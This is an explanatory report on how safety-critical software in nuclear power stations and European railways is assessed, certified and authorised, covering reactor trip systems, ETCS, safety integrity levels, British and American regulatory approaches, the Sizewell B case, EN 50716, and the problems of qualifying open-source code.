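# Auditing and certifying safety-critical software in nuclear power and rail, and the place of open-source code

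## What safety software does in reactors and on railways

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can contribute to death, injury or serious harm to the environment. In nuclear power stations it shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling. On railways it controls signals and points, and limits how fast and how far a train may run. Before an operator may use such software, a public authority must permit it, based on evidence that the owner or supplier has assembled and that competent people outside the project have examined. Most of the rules for that evidence assume that a company wrote the software for a known purpose and under its own control. Open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on, and which normally comes without a warranty, fits that assumption badly but must pass the same examination.

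### A reactor trip, step by step

A safety function is an action that a system must perform to prevent or limit an accident. The best-known one in a nuclear plant is the reactor trip, which rapidly inserts control rods to absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes how a digital protection system carries out the trip in a large pressurised-water reactor proposed for the United States.

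Four separate sets of equipment, called divisions, work in parallel. In each division, a computer reads a quarter of the redundant sensors, performs any calculation the function needs, and compares the result with a limit called the setpoint. If the value crosses the setpoint, the computer sends a "partial trigger" to voting computers in all four divisions. Two partial triggers are enough to produce a trip order, which cuts the current to the coils that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core by gravity. Two kinds of switch, breakers and contactors, can each cut that current independently.

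The vote guards against two opposite errors. One dead sensor cannot block a trip, and one erratic sensor cannot cause a needless one.

Older plants do the same job with relays. *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the analog system at two boiling-water reactors in Pennsylvania. It has two trip systems with two channels each, and it causes a shutdown only if at least one channel trips in each system. Its digital replacement will act when any two of four channels trip, so it will respond to all six possible pairs of tripped channels instead of only four.

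### Keeping trains apart

On a railway, the interlocking provides the basic protection. ETF's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019), from the European Transport Workers' Federation, defines interlocking as the control of signals and points in a way that prevents unsafe conditions. For instance, an interlocking holds a signal at danger while another train occupies the route ahead or while the points lie the wrong way. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, engineers at the signalling manufacturer Thales, write that a wrong output may, in the worst case, lead to a collision.

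The European Train Control System (ETCS) also supervises the train itself. It is meant to replace the roughly 30 mostly incompatible national systems that Pokam and Schäfer (2013) counted across Europe in *CENELEC EN 50128:2011 Requirements for openETCS*. In Level 1, transponders in the track pass information to the train and lineside signals remain necessary, according to IET's *ETCS Modern Rail Transportation Safety*. Level 2 uses continuous radio contact, and lineside signals become optional.

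Railway News' *What is an RBC (Radio Block Centre)?* (2025) describes the Level 2 chain. The interlocking sends route and track-occupancy data to a trackside computer, the radio block centre. The centre calculates a movement authority for each train, which *Movement authority*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA), defines as permission to run to a specific location. The train's on-board computer receives the authority by radio, displays it to the driver and checks the train's speed and position against it. If the driver exceeds the limit, the computer applies the brakes.

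*Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), from the signalling manufacturers' association UNISIG, defines the core hazard as "exceedance of the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS". The words "as advised to ETCS" restrict the hazard to exceeding the limits that ETCS has been given. Any safety claim about a piece of equipment likewise covers only that equipment's behaviour, given its inputs. Interlockings and train detection lie outside ETCS, in what the specification calls the national signalling domain. If an interlocking reports an occupied track as clear, the ETCS equipment can meet all its own requirements while the train runs into another.

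### Random failures and systematic faults

Hardware fails at random, as when a relay sticks or a memory chip loses a bit, and engineers can estimate from experience how often that happens. Duplicating parts helps because two working parts rarely fail in the same hour.

Software fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, not because it wears out, and it fails every time the triggering conditions occur. Such a mistake is a systematic fault, and running extra copies of the program does not protect against it. If all four divisions of a protection system run the same program, they all produce the same wrong output, and the vote accepts it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At Limerick, the designers addressed this risk with a second system on a different computer platform, which can send its own protection commands if the main system fails in this way.

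Testing a finished program cannot be relied on to find every mistake, partly because there are too many cases to test. Two 32-bit readings have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations of values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years. Real systems have many more inputs, and their behaviour also depends on timing and on what happened before. Testers also cannot interpolate between results, as an engineer might with a steel beam that has held both a light and a heavy load, because a program can be right for one set of data and wrong for the next.

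One of the EPR's trip functions protects the fuel from a film of steam that would stop heat escaping. It uses 72 neutron detectors in 12 strings of six. If one detector fails, the software discards the whole string, then sets the trip limit to one of six preset values, depending on how many strings it has lost. If one of those values were wrong, years of normal operation would not reveal it, nor would any test campaign that left out the particular combination of failed detectors and shrinking safety margin needed to expose the error.

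Most tests compare a program with its specification, so a program can pass them all even if the specification omits a hazard. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software calls it widely accepted that assessment cannot stop at testing the end product. The Task Force, made up of regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, also wants to know how people specified, designed and coded the software.

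### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Each level limits dangerous failures per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and per hour for those that act more often or continuously.

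| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Failure of a reactor trip system is measured per demand, because most of the time the system only monitors the reactor. ETCS supervises a moving train continuously, so its limits are set per hour. UNISIG limits the core hazard of ETCS to 10⁻⁹ occurrences per hour for the on-board equipment, and sets the same limit for the trackside equipment that a train meets on a reference journey. Each limit is equivalent to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. Of the on-board limit, 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is allocated to the supervision functions and the rest to message transmission.

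The same on-board equipment also has much looser targets for some functions. When ETCS is not supervising the train's speed and distance, the equipment may fail to show the driver a warning up to 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is too often even for SIL 1. So a statement that a product "is SIL 4" means little unless one knows which function it refers to.

An engineer can add up the failure rates of resistors and relays, but nobody has a comparable table for coding mistakes, and operating hours can support claims of this size only within narrow limits. The standards therefore also use the safety integrity level (SIL) to set how rigorously people must develop and check the software, and UNISIG speaks of a "SIL 4 process". Following that process gives grounds for confidence in the code but does not measure its failure rate. The figures also exclude sabotage. UNISIG treats forged radio messages separately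 because, in its view, nobody can estimate the rate of malicious attacks.

### Nuclear categories A, B and C

Nuclear engineers classify functions by their consequences for safety. The standard IEC 61226 sorts functions that are important to safety into categories A, B and C and leaves the rest unclassified. The Regulator Task Force matches category A with "safety systems", which shut down the reactor, remove leftover heat from the core or limit the consequences of an accident. IEC 60880 is the reference standard for their software. Categories B and C cover less important functions, in systems the Task Force calls "safety related". A less demanding standard, IEC 62138, covers the software in these systems.

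The term "safety-related" can be confusing. In American usage it refers to the top class, which includes the Limerick protection system, but in the international usage above, a safety related system is one step below the top.

Probability plays a secondary role in the nuclear scheme. Most members of the Task Force would relax some IEC 60880 requirements for a category A function if it needs only modest reliability, meaning a failure probability between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻² per demand. Their example is airborne radiation detectors that would isolate the containment only if the main protection system had already missed a loss of coolant.

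A program's class depends on the function it serves. The same library could be category A in a trip computer and unclassified in an office at the same site. Supporting software can need the same class as the system it supports. A program that loads calibration data into a safety system does, unless somebody checks the data independently by a different method or demonstrates that the program cannot corrupt the system or its data.

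### The safety case

A safety case presents the evidence as part of a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear regulators also call this a "safety demonstration". One common approach is to build it from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that people can agree to be true or false, the evidence is the facts that support it, and the argument is the explanation of why those facts are sufficient.

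Under the structure that the Regulator Task Force recommends, the claim that a reactor will trip if coolant pressure rises too high breaks into three smaller claims: that the specified limit and response time are right for the plant, that the hardware and software implement them correctly, and that the first two claims will stay true through years of maintenance and modification. A test report may support the claim about implementation but not the claim about the limit, which needs an analysis of how the plant behaves in an accident.

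The Task Force expects evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the people involved. It also requires the safety case to address contrary evidence, such as failed tests. Compliance with a standard can count as evidence, but the Task Force warns that compliance alone often fails to show convincingly that a system is safe enough for its application. It criticizes more bluntly attempts to "juggle with assumptions" during licensing negotiations, when an applicant reinterprets the hypotheses about a plant until they support the reliability claim.

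### Law, standard, certificate, authorisation

People often say that software "is certified" when they mean one of several different things.

Laws usually set duties in broad terms. US regulations require reactor protection systems to have an "extremely high probability" of performing their safety functions when foreseeable disturbances occur, but that clause does not specify how to write a program that achieves this. Laws also determine who must comply. An amendment to the EU's signalling regulation exempts equipment in service by 28 September 2023, but upgrading or renewing that equipment can bring it back under the rules.

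Technical standards supply the detail. Experts agree on the text in a body such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and a standard becomes binding only when a law, licence or contract requires it. The Belgian and Swedish nuclear regulators do not mandate any of the software standards they normally apply; the applicant selects standards case by case and justifies the choice. In the United States, the NRC endorses many industry standards as acceptable ways to meet its regulations, but allows other ways. US regulations also incorporate one edition of IEEE 603, a standard on nuclear safety systems, which makes that edition legally binding.

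A component certificate is a third party's statement that a given version of a component meets a standard under stated conditions. It is useful, but it is not permission to operate anything. Some countries grant type approvals independently of any plant. The Regulator Task Force likewise says that these approvals can demonstrate only the component's properties, and that assessing the software in its actual plant remains essential.

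Authorisation is the legal permission to put a particular plant, train or signalling system into use. On 2 January 2026, acting on an application from September 2022, the NRC amended the licences of both Limerick reactors so that their owner, Constellation, could install the digital protection system. Limerick is the first operating US plant approved to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one (NRC, 2026). The new system runs on a platform that combines commercial-grade hardware with previously developed software. The NRC had already approved the platform in general, but its staff still had to examine its use at Limerick. They found "reasonable assurance" that the work would not endanger the public. The licences require Constellation to finish seismic, environmental and electromagnetic tests of critical hardware before each reactor restarts with the new system. The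 permission and the duties belong to Constellation as licence holder, and the platform's maker received no right to install it elsewhere.

### What "open source" means here

Software is open-source if its licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the source code for any purpose, including use in a reactor or on a railway. Under common licences such as the MIT licence and the GNU General Public License, the authors supply the code "as is", without a warranty that it suits any particular purpose, and, as far as the law allows, accept no liability for damage.

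EN 50128, the European standard for railway software that EN 50716 has since replaced, used a looser definition. As Pokam and Schäfer reproduce it, open-source software was source code available to the public "with relaxed or non-existent copyright restrictions". This is slightly inaccurate, since open-source licences normally rely on copyright. More importantly, EN 50128 counted all software developed before the application in question as pre-existing, and named open-source software alongside commercial products. Open-source code therefore had to meet the same acceptance rules as any other reused software. The nuclear Regulator Task Force instead counts software as pre-existing if it came from a development process that the people responsible for the project did not control. Most open-source code is pre-existing under either definition.

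An open-source licence sets out what people may do with code, not how they must write it, so a signalling supplier could develop a program under full SIL 4 discipline and publish it on the day of delivery. More often, a safety engineer wants to reuse a program that volunteers and companies wrote for general purposes. The engineer can take evidence about the product directly from the public source code, and the Regulator Task Force regards such evidence as invaluable. Records of the development process and of the developers' competence are harder to obtain. The licence's warranty disclaimer does not relieve the user of any duty. UNISIG makes the supplier of ETCS equipment responsible for demonstrating that the equipment meets the safety requirements, whoever wrote the code inside.

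## How nuclear regulators examine safety software

The organisation that holds a plant's nuclear licence, called the licensee, is responsible for the plant's safety and must make the case that its safety software is good enough. The regulator examines that case, asks questions and decides whether to give permission.

Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in England, is a useful example because its examination has run for many years. Its two reactors are EPRs, closely related to the American design whose four-division trip system is described above. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, questioned the layout of the protection system long before the licensee chose a tool for writing the final program.

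### A common position without the force of law

The common position that the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software revised in 2026 is the fullest shared account of what regulators expect. Eleven regulators and technical support bodies, including ONR, endorse it. The work began in 1994, when two European Commission groups asked experts to reach a consensus on licensing software.

In this document, "shall" marks a practice that all the members consider necessary, and "should" marks one that most of them support. Neither word creates a legal duty. The members state that the document is not a standard, a set of international regulations or a replacement for national policy. A licensee may propose an alternative, although the members expect it to be hard to justify. A licensee that follows every "shall" practice may still need to do more.

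The NRC is not a member of the Task Force, but its staff have attended meetings since 2009 and commented on drafts. It does not endorse the document for its own regulatory use. Birla and Carte (2026), who work for the NRC, explain in *An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors* that the agency published the 2022 revision as a technical reference in May 2026. The NRC added two appendices to help its staff use the text when they next change US guidance. Its edition does not include the 2026 changes to the chapters on pre-existing software, tools, independent assessment and operating experience.

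### Agreeing on the evidence first

The common position requires the licensee and the regulator to agree on a safety demonstration plan at the start of a project. The plan sets out which claims the licensee will make about the system, what evidence will support each one, and who will produce that evidence and when. It also names the standards the licensee will use and justifies any departure from them. The plan can span several documents, but it must cover all the software in systems important to safety, including firmware and pre-existing code. It must therefore cover an open-source library inside a purchased module, even if the licensee did not choose that library.

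Some evidence is very hard to create afterwards, such as what a design review would have revealed if it had been held on time. Early agreement can also save work. According to the Task Force, licensees have sometimes been able to drop evidence that their usual procedures would have produced, because no claim depended on it.

Results rarely match the plan exactly. Suppose a licensee claims that a trip signal will leave the computer within 100 milliseconds, but it takes 120 when measured. The parties can accept the weaker claim if the accident analysis allows it, change the design, add a compensating claim, or look for more evidence. The Task Force wants them to settle this as soon as the measurement is available, and expects the licensee to keep the plan and the safety case up to date throughout the system's life.

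Early discussion with the regulator changed the design of Hinkley Point C. When ONR assessed the British version of the EPR, it objected to the complexity of the control systems, the many connections between them and the lack of displays and manual controls of the highest safety class. The designers, EDF and AREVA, offered to add the missing displays and controls and a backup system that does not use computers. They also agreed to claim less reliability for the computer-based systems. Finally, they agreed that the protection system would send data to less important systems but receive none over the network, so that a fault in an office-grade display could not spread to the trip computers.

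To close the issue, ONR also required a justification for the few hardwired links that still led into the protection system, and for the revised reliability figures for each system and for the systems combined. The parties also set the scope of the independent checks, which would consist of statistical testing, static analysis (examining a program without running it) and validation of the compiler.

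### Evidence about product, process and people

The Task Force warns that collecting evidence about the product, the process and the people is not enough, because each item has to support a particular claim. An engineer's training certificate proves little about a voting algorithm, but it may matter a good deal if the safety case relies on that engineer's review of the algorithm.

Regulators inspect how software is developed as well as reviewing documents. In 2021 ONR agreed that the licensee of Hinkley Point C could use the Funbase tool to develop the protection system's application software. In December 2022 inspectors went to see how the project was using it (ONR, 2022). They looked at people, process and product to judge whether this way of working would give enough confidence in the final system. Tools need this scrutiny because a mistake in one can put the same error into every program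 it helps to produce.

Strictly, a system complies with a standard when it meets every clause and the licensee can prove it. The Task Force notes that people in software development often call a program compliant when it meets most of a standard. The licensee then has to justify each gap by showing that it did something equally good.

### How the demands rise with the safety class

Regulators do not examine every program on a site equally closely. The Task Force gives an example of how demands might rise for pre-existing software, and warns that its list is not complete. The main differences are these:

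| | Not important to safety | Safety related | Safety system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Professional level | General plan for the whole lifecycle | Plan specific to the project, with a review after each phase |
| Specification | Complete and clear | Safety functions also identifiable | Also traceable through development |
| Verification | By the supplier | At the end of development | At the end of each design phase |
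| Independent work | None listed | Validation | Verification, validation and assessment |
| Documents | None listed | Auditable proof that requirements are met | One integrated, auditable set |
| Operating record | None listed | Relevant and documented | Relevant and documented |

For reused code, the important difference is between safety related systems (middle column) and safety systems (right-hand column). In a safety related system, a licensee may sometimes make up for missing development records by limiting how the software is used, analysing the consequences of its failures, testing its functions and showing a good operating record. In the example, a safety system needs evidence that somebody verified the software at the end of each design phase, which an open-source project cannot supply if it never worked in phases.

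The grades set how much checking the licensee needs to do before it can be confident in the software. The Task Force insists that lower grades do not permit worse software, because nobody can specify software quality in measured amounts. Lower grades may allow relaxed requirements in areas such as documentation, the validation of development tools and the independence of the checking team, but the Task Force is much more reluctant to relax defences against common-cause failure.

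Little evidence supports this way of grading. A study group advising the UK's nuclear safety authorities found that when developers relax their procedures for a less important system, the effect on its reliability is generally unpredictable (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*). Few people have measured how many dangerous faults a given review or coverage target removes. The group still saw a logical case for spending more effort where a failure would do more harm, since that effort removes at least some sources of doubt.

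### Who may assess, and what they must assess

For a safety system, the common position requires an independent assessment, commissioned by the supplier or the licensee and separate from the regulator's own review. The assessors must be competent for that kind of system and have had no part in developing, buying or producing the system itself. They must also belong to an organisation independent of the supplier, which rules out the supplier's own test department.

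The rule protects assessors from project pressure. An assessor who finds a serious fault a month before fuel loading must be able to report it without fear of losing a contract or damaging their career. But outside assessors may lack documents or may not know the system well enough to ask good questions, and the Task Force treats this as a risk that the project has to manage.

Assessors must examine the final version of the software. If the supplier changes even one line after the assessment, the assessors have examined a different program, and someone must work out the effects of the change. They also examine the development process, the staff, the tools and the documents. Where practicable, they use different tools and techniques from the developers, because two teams that use the same analyser can miss the same faults. If they have to use the same tools or techniques, they must explain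 why in their plan and, if possible, apply them differently.

The assessors list every requirement that the developers have not adequately implemented, justified or understood, and the developers respond. A response alone does not close a finding, because all safety questions must be resolved and the assessors comment on the responses in their final report.

A generic assessment can cover a reusable component such as a computer platform. Before a licensee relies on it, someone must check that the planned configuration and use match what the first assessors examined, and the application still needs its own assessment. At Hinkley Point C, the engineering consultancy Atkins took on the job of verifying the protection software and planned to use MALPAS, a static-analysis tool that translates code into a mathematical form, traces how data moves through it and compares its behaviour with a specification.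 Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes the job as the largest formal proof yet attempted with MALPAS.

### The British approach: two legs and a limit

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the British regulator, ONR, sets out two "legs" for examining safety software. In the first, "production excellence", the licensee shows that the developers followed current standards, worked under a modern quality system and tested every function. In the second, independent confidence-building measures, a team independent of the suppliers searches the finished product for faults and checks the design process and the test programme. The guide was due for review in December 2026.

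The first leg often has gaps, for instance because a supplier never recorded its design reviews. The licensee then needs a compensating activity aimed at each gap, such as additional static analysis. It cannot count the same work again as independent confidence-building. To use static analysis for both purposes, it needs a sufficiently different method for the second, such as another tool.

The legs also affect each other. If the independent team finds many faults, ONR takes this as evidence against the production process. As well as correcting those faults, the licensee has to search for similar errors elsewhere, restore confidence in the process and repeat enough of the independent checks. This rule is sensible because finding many faults suggests that others remain undetected.

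For a class 1 system, the highest class, the detailed expectations include:

- tests that run every line of code and cover its branches and paths;
- translation of the machine code back into a form that engineers can compare with the specification, to reveal anything the compiler added or altered;
- a test of the whole system on site for an extended period, for example 12 months, before active commissioning.

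These examinations require extensive access to the product. ONR notes that static analysis of ready-made equipment requires access to the code, so the licensee depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. The licensee does not need that cooperation to obtain open-source code.

ONR also limits how much reliability a licensee may claim. Without a robust justification, it accepts a failure probability of only about 0.3 per demand for a computer-based system, hardly better than expecting the system to fail one time in three. With the two legs in place, the guide gives these starting points:

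| System class | Techniques expected | Claim normally accepted | Best claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

The figures are failures per demand, or dangerous failures per year for systems that work continuously. The techniques come from IEC 61508, which grades its recommendations. The standard recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4, but does not strictly require it at any level (Teikari and Nevalainen, 2014, *Comparison of software safety standards IEC 61508-3 and IEC 62138*).

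ONR asks for the full set of SIL 4 techniques but allows only the weakest reliability claim in the SIL 4 range. The Task Force also calls for "extreme caution" towards any claim of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system. A licensee may not reach 10⁻⁴ by multiplying the failure probabilities of four systems that each fail one time in ten, because all four might fail together.

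### Sizewell B

This approach grew out of the case of Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the east coast of England that began supplying electricity in 1995. Its designers planned two protection systems. A minister told the UK Parliament that the primary system would use computers and protect against all faults, while a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989).

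The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor, refused to allow fuel into the Sizewell B reactor until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system, according to Hansard (1990). It also published its requirements for the software, and the government praised this in Hansard's *Sizewell B* as a sign of openness. The inspectors had no settled method for judging such a program, so they wrote a "special case procedure", which Hunns and Wainwright (1992) explain in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*.

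The program had about 100,000 lines. Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* cites a figure of 250 person-years for the work the regulators' demands involved, or 400 lines per person per year, about two per working day. At that rate, a million lines would take 2,500 person-years. Tools have improved since the 1990s, but this rate helps explain why designers keep category A software small and why a large general-purpose program is a poor candidate for category A, whether or not it is open-source.

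Reviewers read the documents and code for the Sizewell B primary protection system, and an independent team assessed them and followed up the answers. Others traced each requirement to the code that implemented it. Analysts also applied MALPAS, a static analysis tool, to the program. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this analysis, which was retrospective because the developers had not written the code with it in mind. Static analysis of source code cannot reveal an error that the compiler introduces, so engineers also compared the source with the contents of the memory chips that would go into the plant.

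Finally, the engineers ran the system against simulated accidents. A test harness fed it randomly chosen sequences of changing plant readings to see whether it tripped when it should. Tests like these can support a numerical claim about reliability. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below p, the testers need to bring this chance down to 1%, which takes about 4.6/p tests without a failure.

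A claim of 10⁻³ therefore needs about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a claim of 10⁻⁴ needs 46,000. Littlewood and colleagues report that one test at Sizewell B took about five minutes on average. At that rate, a single harness running day and night would need 16 days for 10⁻³, 160 days for 10⁻⁴ and more than four years for 10⁻⁵.

The calculation holds only if the simulated accidents resemble real ones in kind and frequency, the tests are independent, and the testers recognise every wrong answer. If a test reveals a fault and the developers correct it, the earlier successful tests were run on the old version of the program.

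The safety case for Sizewell B needed a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand from the computer-based system and a stricter 10⁻⁴ from the hardwired one, although the hardwired system was less capable. Welbourne's round figures help to explain why two systems were necessary. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, may occur up to ten times a year, while national regulators typically wanted all releases together to occur less than once in a million years. Protection against the frequent faults therefore has to fail less than once in ten million demands, which is 10⁻³ times 10⁻⁴. For a fault that occurs once in a thousand years, the computer-based system alone would meet the target of once in a million years.

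Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently. That assumption is easier to defend when one system is hardwired and the other is a computer, because hardwired equipment cannot share a software fault. Littlewood's group considered the assumption unbelievable when applied to extreme reliability claims for two software systems.

The group accepted that software can be far more reliable than anyone can show before it enters service. It cited aircraft software that had run for years without failure, but noted that a regulator has to decide before the software is in use. It also urged those involved at Sizewell B to record their experience in detail while they still remembered it.

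### The American approach: criteria, review and inspection

American reviewers start from rules. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50) sets 18 quality-assurance criteria, including ones for design control, purchasing, testing, corrective action and audits. A licensee may delegate the work to a supplier but remains responsible for it. IEEE 603 adds design criteria, such as the rule that no single failure may prevent a protective action. IEEE 7-4.3.2 applies these criteria to computers, with requirements for software development, verification and configuration control.

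These standards have influence abroad. The Task Force's survey of national practice lists IEEE 7-4.3.2 for Belgium, Canada, Spain and South Korea.

The licensee of an operating plant normally applies for a licence amendment to install a new digital protection system. NRC staff compare the design and development plans with the criteria, question the applicant, audit documents and set out their reasoning in a safety evaluation. NRC inspectors also visit suppliers to check whether their quality programmes satisfy Appendix B in practice. A part from outside such a programme must go through commercial-grade dedication, a separate acceptance process.

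The British and American regulators want much of the same evidence but judge it differently. NRC staff check whether a design meets the criteria or offers an acceptable alternative. In Britain, licensees must convince inspectors that the system is safe and that they have done everything reasonably practicable to reduce risk. UK law requires them to keep reducing risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

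In the 1990s this led to a difference in effort. Welbourne writes that under the American-style process that some other countries adopted, a contractor reviewed the design and the verification work, and could choose to analyse only samples of the code. He considered this simpler than the British process. Neither regulator relies on numbers alone. The NRC has long declined to treat a numerical reliability goal as sufficient proof, and ONR expects the case for software to rest mainly on engineering arguments.

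The American rules are under revision. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Amending Appendix B or the regulation that incorporates IEEE 603 still requires a completed NRC rulemaking, so an applicant has to check which text is in force when it files. Under the existing rules, the Limerick application took more than three years.

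### "Too long, too costly, too prescriptive"

Reviews of that length are a long-standing complaint. *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems* (Birla, Carte and colleagues, 2024) reports that American plant operators think the approval of digital protection systems takes too long, costs too much and has an uncertain outcome. They also find the guidance too prescriptive, especially about diversity, the use of dissimilar systems to back each other up. The paper was written by staff of the NRC, the regulator the operators are criticising.

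The operators want the NRC to take more account of risk. They argue that the regulator should demand less assurance for a protection system if an analysis of the whole plant shows that its failure would add little danger. The NRC staff reply that diversity covers the uncertainty that remains after all the other checks. An operator who wants less diversity must first reduce that uncertainty and improve the risk analysis, which "could be a long road". The staff have a point, because the proposed analysis needs a failure probability for the software, and that figure is in doubt. A research report for ONR concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

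The two sides disagree less about cost than they appear to. The Task Force admits that several nuclear software projects suffered "costly delays", and it blames deficiencies that better-coordinated development and qualification could have mitigated. Birla and colleagues cite studies from other industries in which the cost of correcting a defect grows exponentially the later it is found. They hope to cut time and cost by having developers produce mathematical evidence as they design, instead of having analysts reconstruct it afterwards, as at Sizewell B. NRC research has demonstrated the idea on a small protection system but has yet to show the savings in a licensed plant.

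The complaints about prescription and uncertainty also conflict. Under detailed rules, an applicant knows what will be enough, but may have to do work that does not suit the design. The British approach leaves the choice of methods to the licensee, who may then learn late that the inspectors want more. Welbourne advised caution about proposing computer-based protection at all, because nobody could predict the cost of getting it accepted. An agreed safety demonstration plan reduces this risk but does not remove it. ONR aims to fix the agreed techniques for the whole project, but may still ask a licensee to consider a new measure that could significantly improve safety.

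The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argues that in Britain's wider regulatory system, many people have the power to block change but few have a reason to enable it. It calls for radical reform across government departments.

A more practical way for suppliers to save money is to qualify a computer platform once and use it in many plants. In *Certification of software in safety-critical I&C systems of nuclear power plants*, Nevalainen, Halminen and colleagues describe how Finnish engineers qualify the platform separately from the plant-specific application, because doing both together can be very slow and expensive. A certificate for the platform normally remains valid for later deliveries of the same software version. An open-source project that publishes a new version every few weeks gains little from this unless somebody chooses one version, keeps it unchanged and pays for its assessment.

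## How railway software is assessed and authorised

A nuclear regulator may follow one protection system for years, from its first layout to fuel loading. On a European railway, several organisations divide that work. The authority that gives final permission relies largely on documents the others have signed, each of which covers only part of the system.

### From hazard to safety case

Under EU Regulation 402/2013, the organisation that wants to change the railway, called the proposer, decides whether the change is significant for safety. It considers, among other things, how new and complex the design is and how bad a failure could be. If the change is significant, the proposer must list the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the design with a similar system already in accepted use, or estimating the risk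 directly.

European standards supply the engineering method. EN 50126 covers the whole system, from concept to decommissioning. Under it, engineers identify the hazards, decide how far each risk must be reduced and set safety requirements to match. They then choose an architecture and allocate the requirements to its parts, including the software.

Suppose a railway imposes a temporary speed limit before a level crossing because people using the crossing cannot see trains early enough. A signaller enters the limit at a terminal, a server stores it, the radio block centre sends it to the train, and the on-board computer enforces it. If any of these systems loses the limit, the train may reach the crossing too fast. Engineers can give one of the systems a lower safety integrity level only if another safeguard would catch its failures and would not fail for the same reason.

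EN 50129 sets out what evidence a safety case for signalling electronics must contain. The European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) published the latest edition, *Railway Application*, in 2026. National bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw standards that conflict with it, including the 2018 edition.

Under EN 50129, a supplier can write a generic safety case for a product that many railways will buy and another for a class of applications. Each installation still needs its own safety case because the track layout, data and neighbouring equipment differ. Generic evidence comes with application conditions, which the next user must meet. The aim is for railways in different countries to accept the same generic evidence without repeating the work, but CENELEC does not extend this aim to individual installations. The standard leaves the approval process to the safety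 authorities.

### What EN 50716 requires

The software standard is EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). It replaced EN 50128 for signalling software and EN 50657 for software on trains. National bodies publish the same text under their own prefixes, so the Norwegian edition is CENELEC's *NEK EN 50716:2023* (2023).

CENELEC states in the introduction to its standard that nobody can yet prove a reasonably complex safety program to be free of mistakes, especially in its specification and design. The standard therefore concentrates on how people should work and what records they should keep.

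Railway software has five integrity levels. The lowest, Basic Integrity, is for functions that affect safety too little to need safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and the others are SIL 1 to SIL 4. SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the same techniques, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4. A supplier that has properly developed a program to SIL 3 has therefore used the techniques required for SIL 4, but the system around the program must still meet a stricter limit on dangerous failures at SIL 4.

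At the start, the project team writes plans for quality assurance, configuration management, verification and validation. Each later document must carry forward the requirements of the one before it without contradicting it, so that an assessor can trace a requirement through the design and code to a test. A test specification states the expected results, the required coverage and the criteria for completing the tests. The test report lists the testers and the exact hardware and software versions used.

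CENELEC does not require a particular development model. Teams can work in iterations and combine documents. They can also leave out a step if they justify the omission and the validator agrees.

A verifier, a validator and an assessor check the software. The verifier checks that the output of each phase meets that phase's requirements. The validator judges whether the software meets its requirements and suits its intended use, and nobody may release it for operation without the validator's authorisation. The assessor is outside the project team and judges both the software and how the team developed it. CENELEC gives two reasons for separating these people from the developers: different people are less likely to share a misconception, and those who judge safety should be free from pressure by colleagues, managers or commercial interests.

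| Rule | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Verifiers and validators may not manage requirements, design the software or write it | All levels |
| The validator may not be the project manager or the configuration manager | All levels |
| Developers and validators may not report to or supervise each other | All levels |
| The project must have an assessor | SIL 1 to 4 |
| People who designed or wrote a component may not act as its tester | SIL 1 to 4 |
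| The validator may not report to the project manager | SIL 3 and 4 |
| If a validator also does verification, a second validator must review that work | SIL 3 and 4 |

Developers' own tests can still count as evidence if the developers document them fully and the verifier or validator records why the tests are acceptable. But in many small open-source projects, one person writes, reviews and releases a change, which breaks these rules even at Basic Integrity.

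The assessor may work for the supplier but must be organisationally independent of the project. This is looser than the common position of the nuclear regulators, which requires assessors of a safety system to come from outside the supplier's organisation. The railway assessor has access to all project documents throughout development, evaluates the competence of the staff, can witness tests and can ask for more verification.

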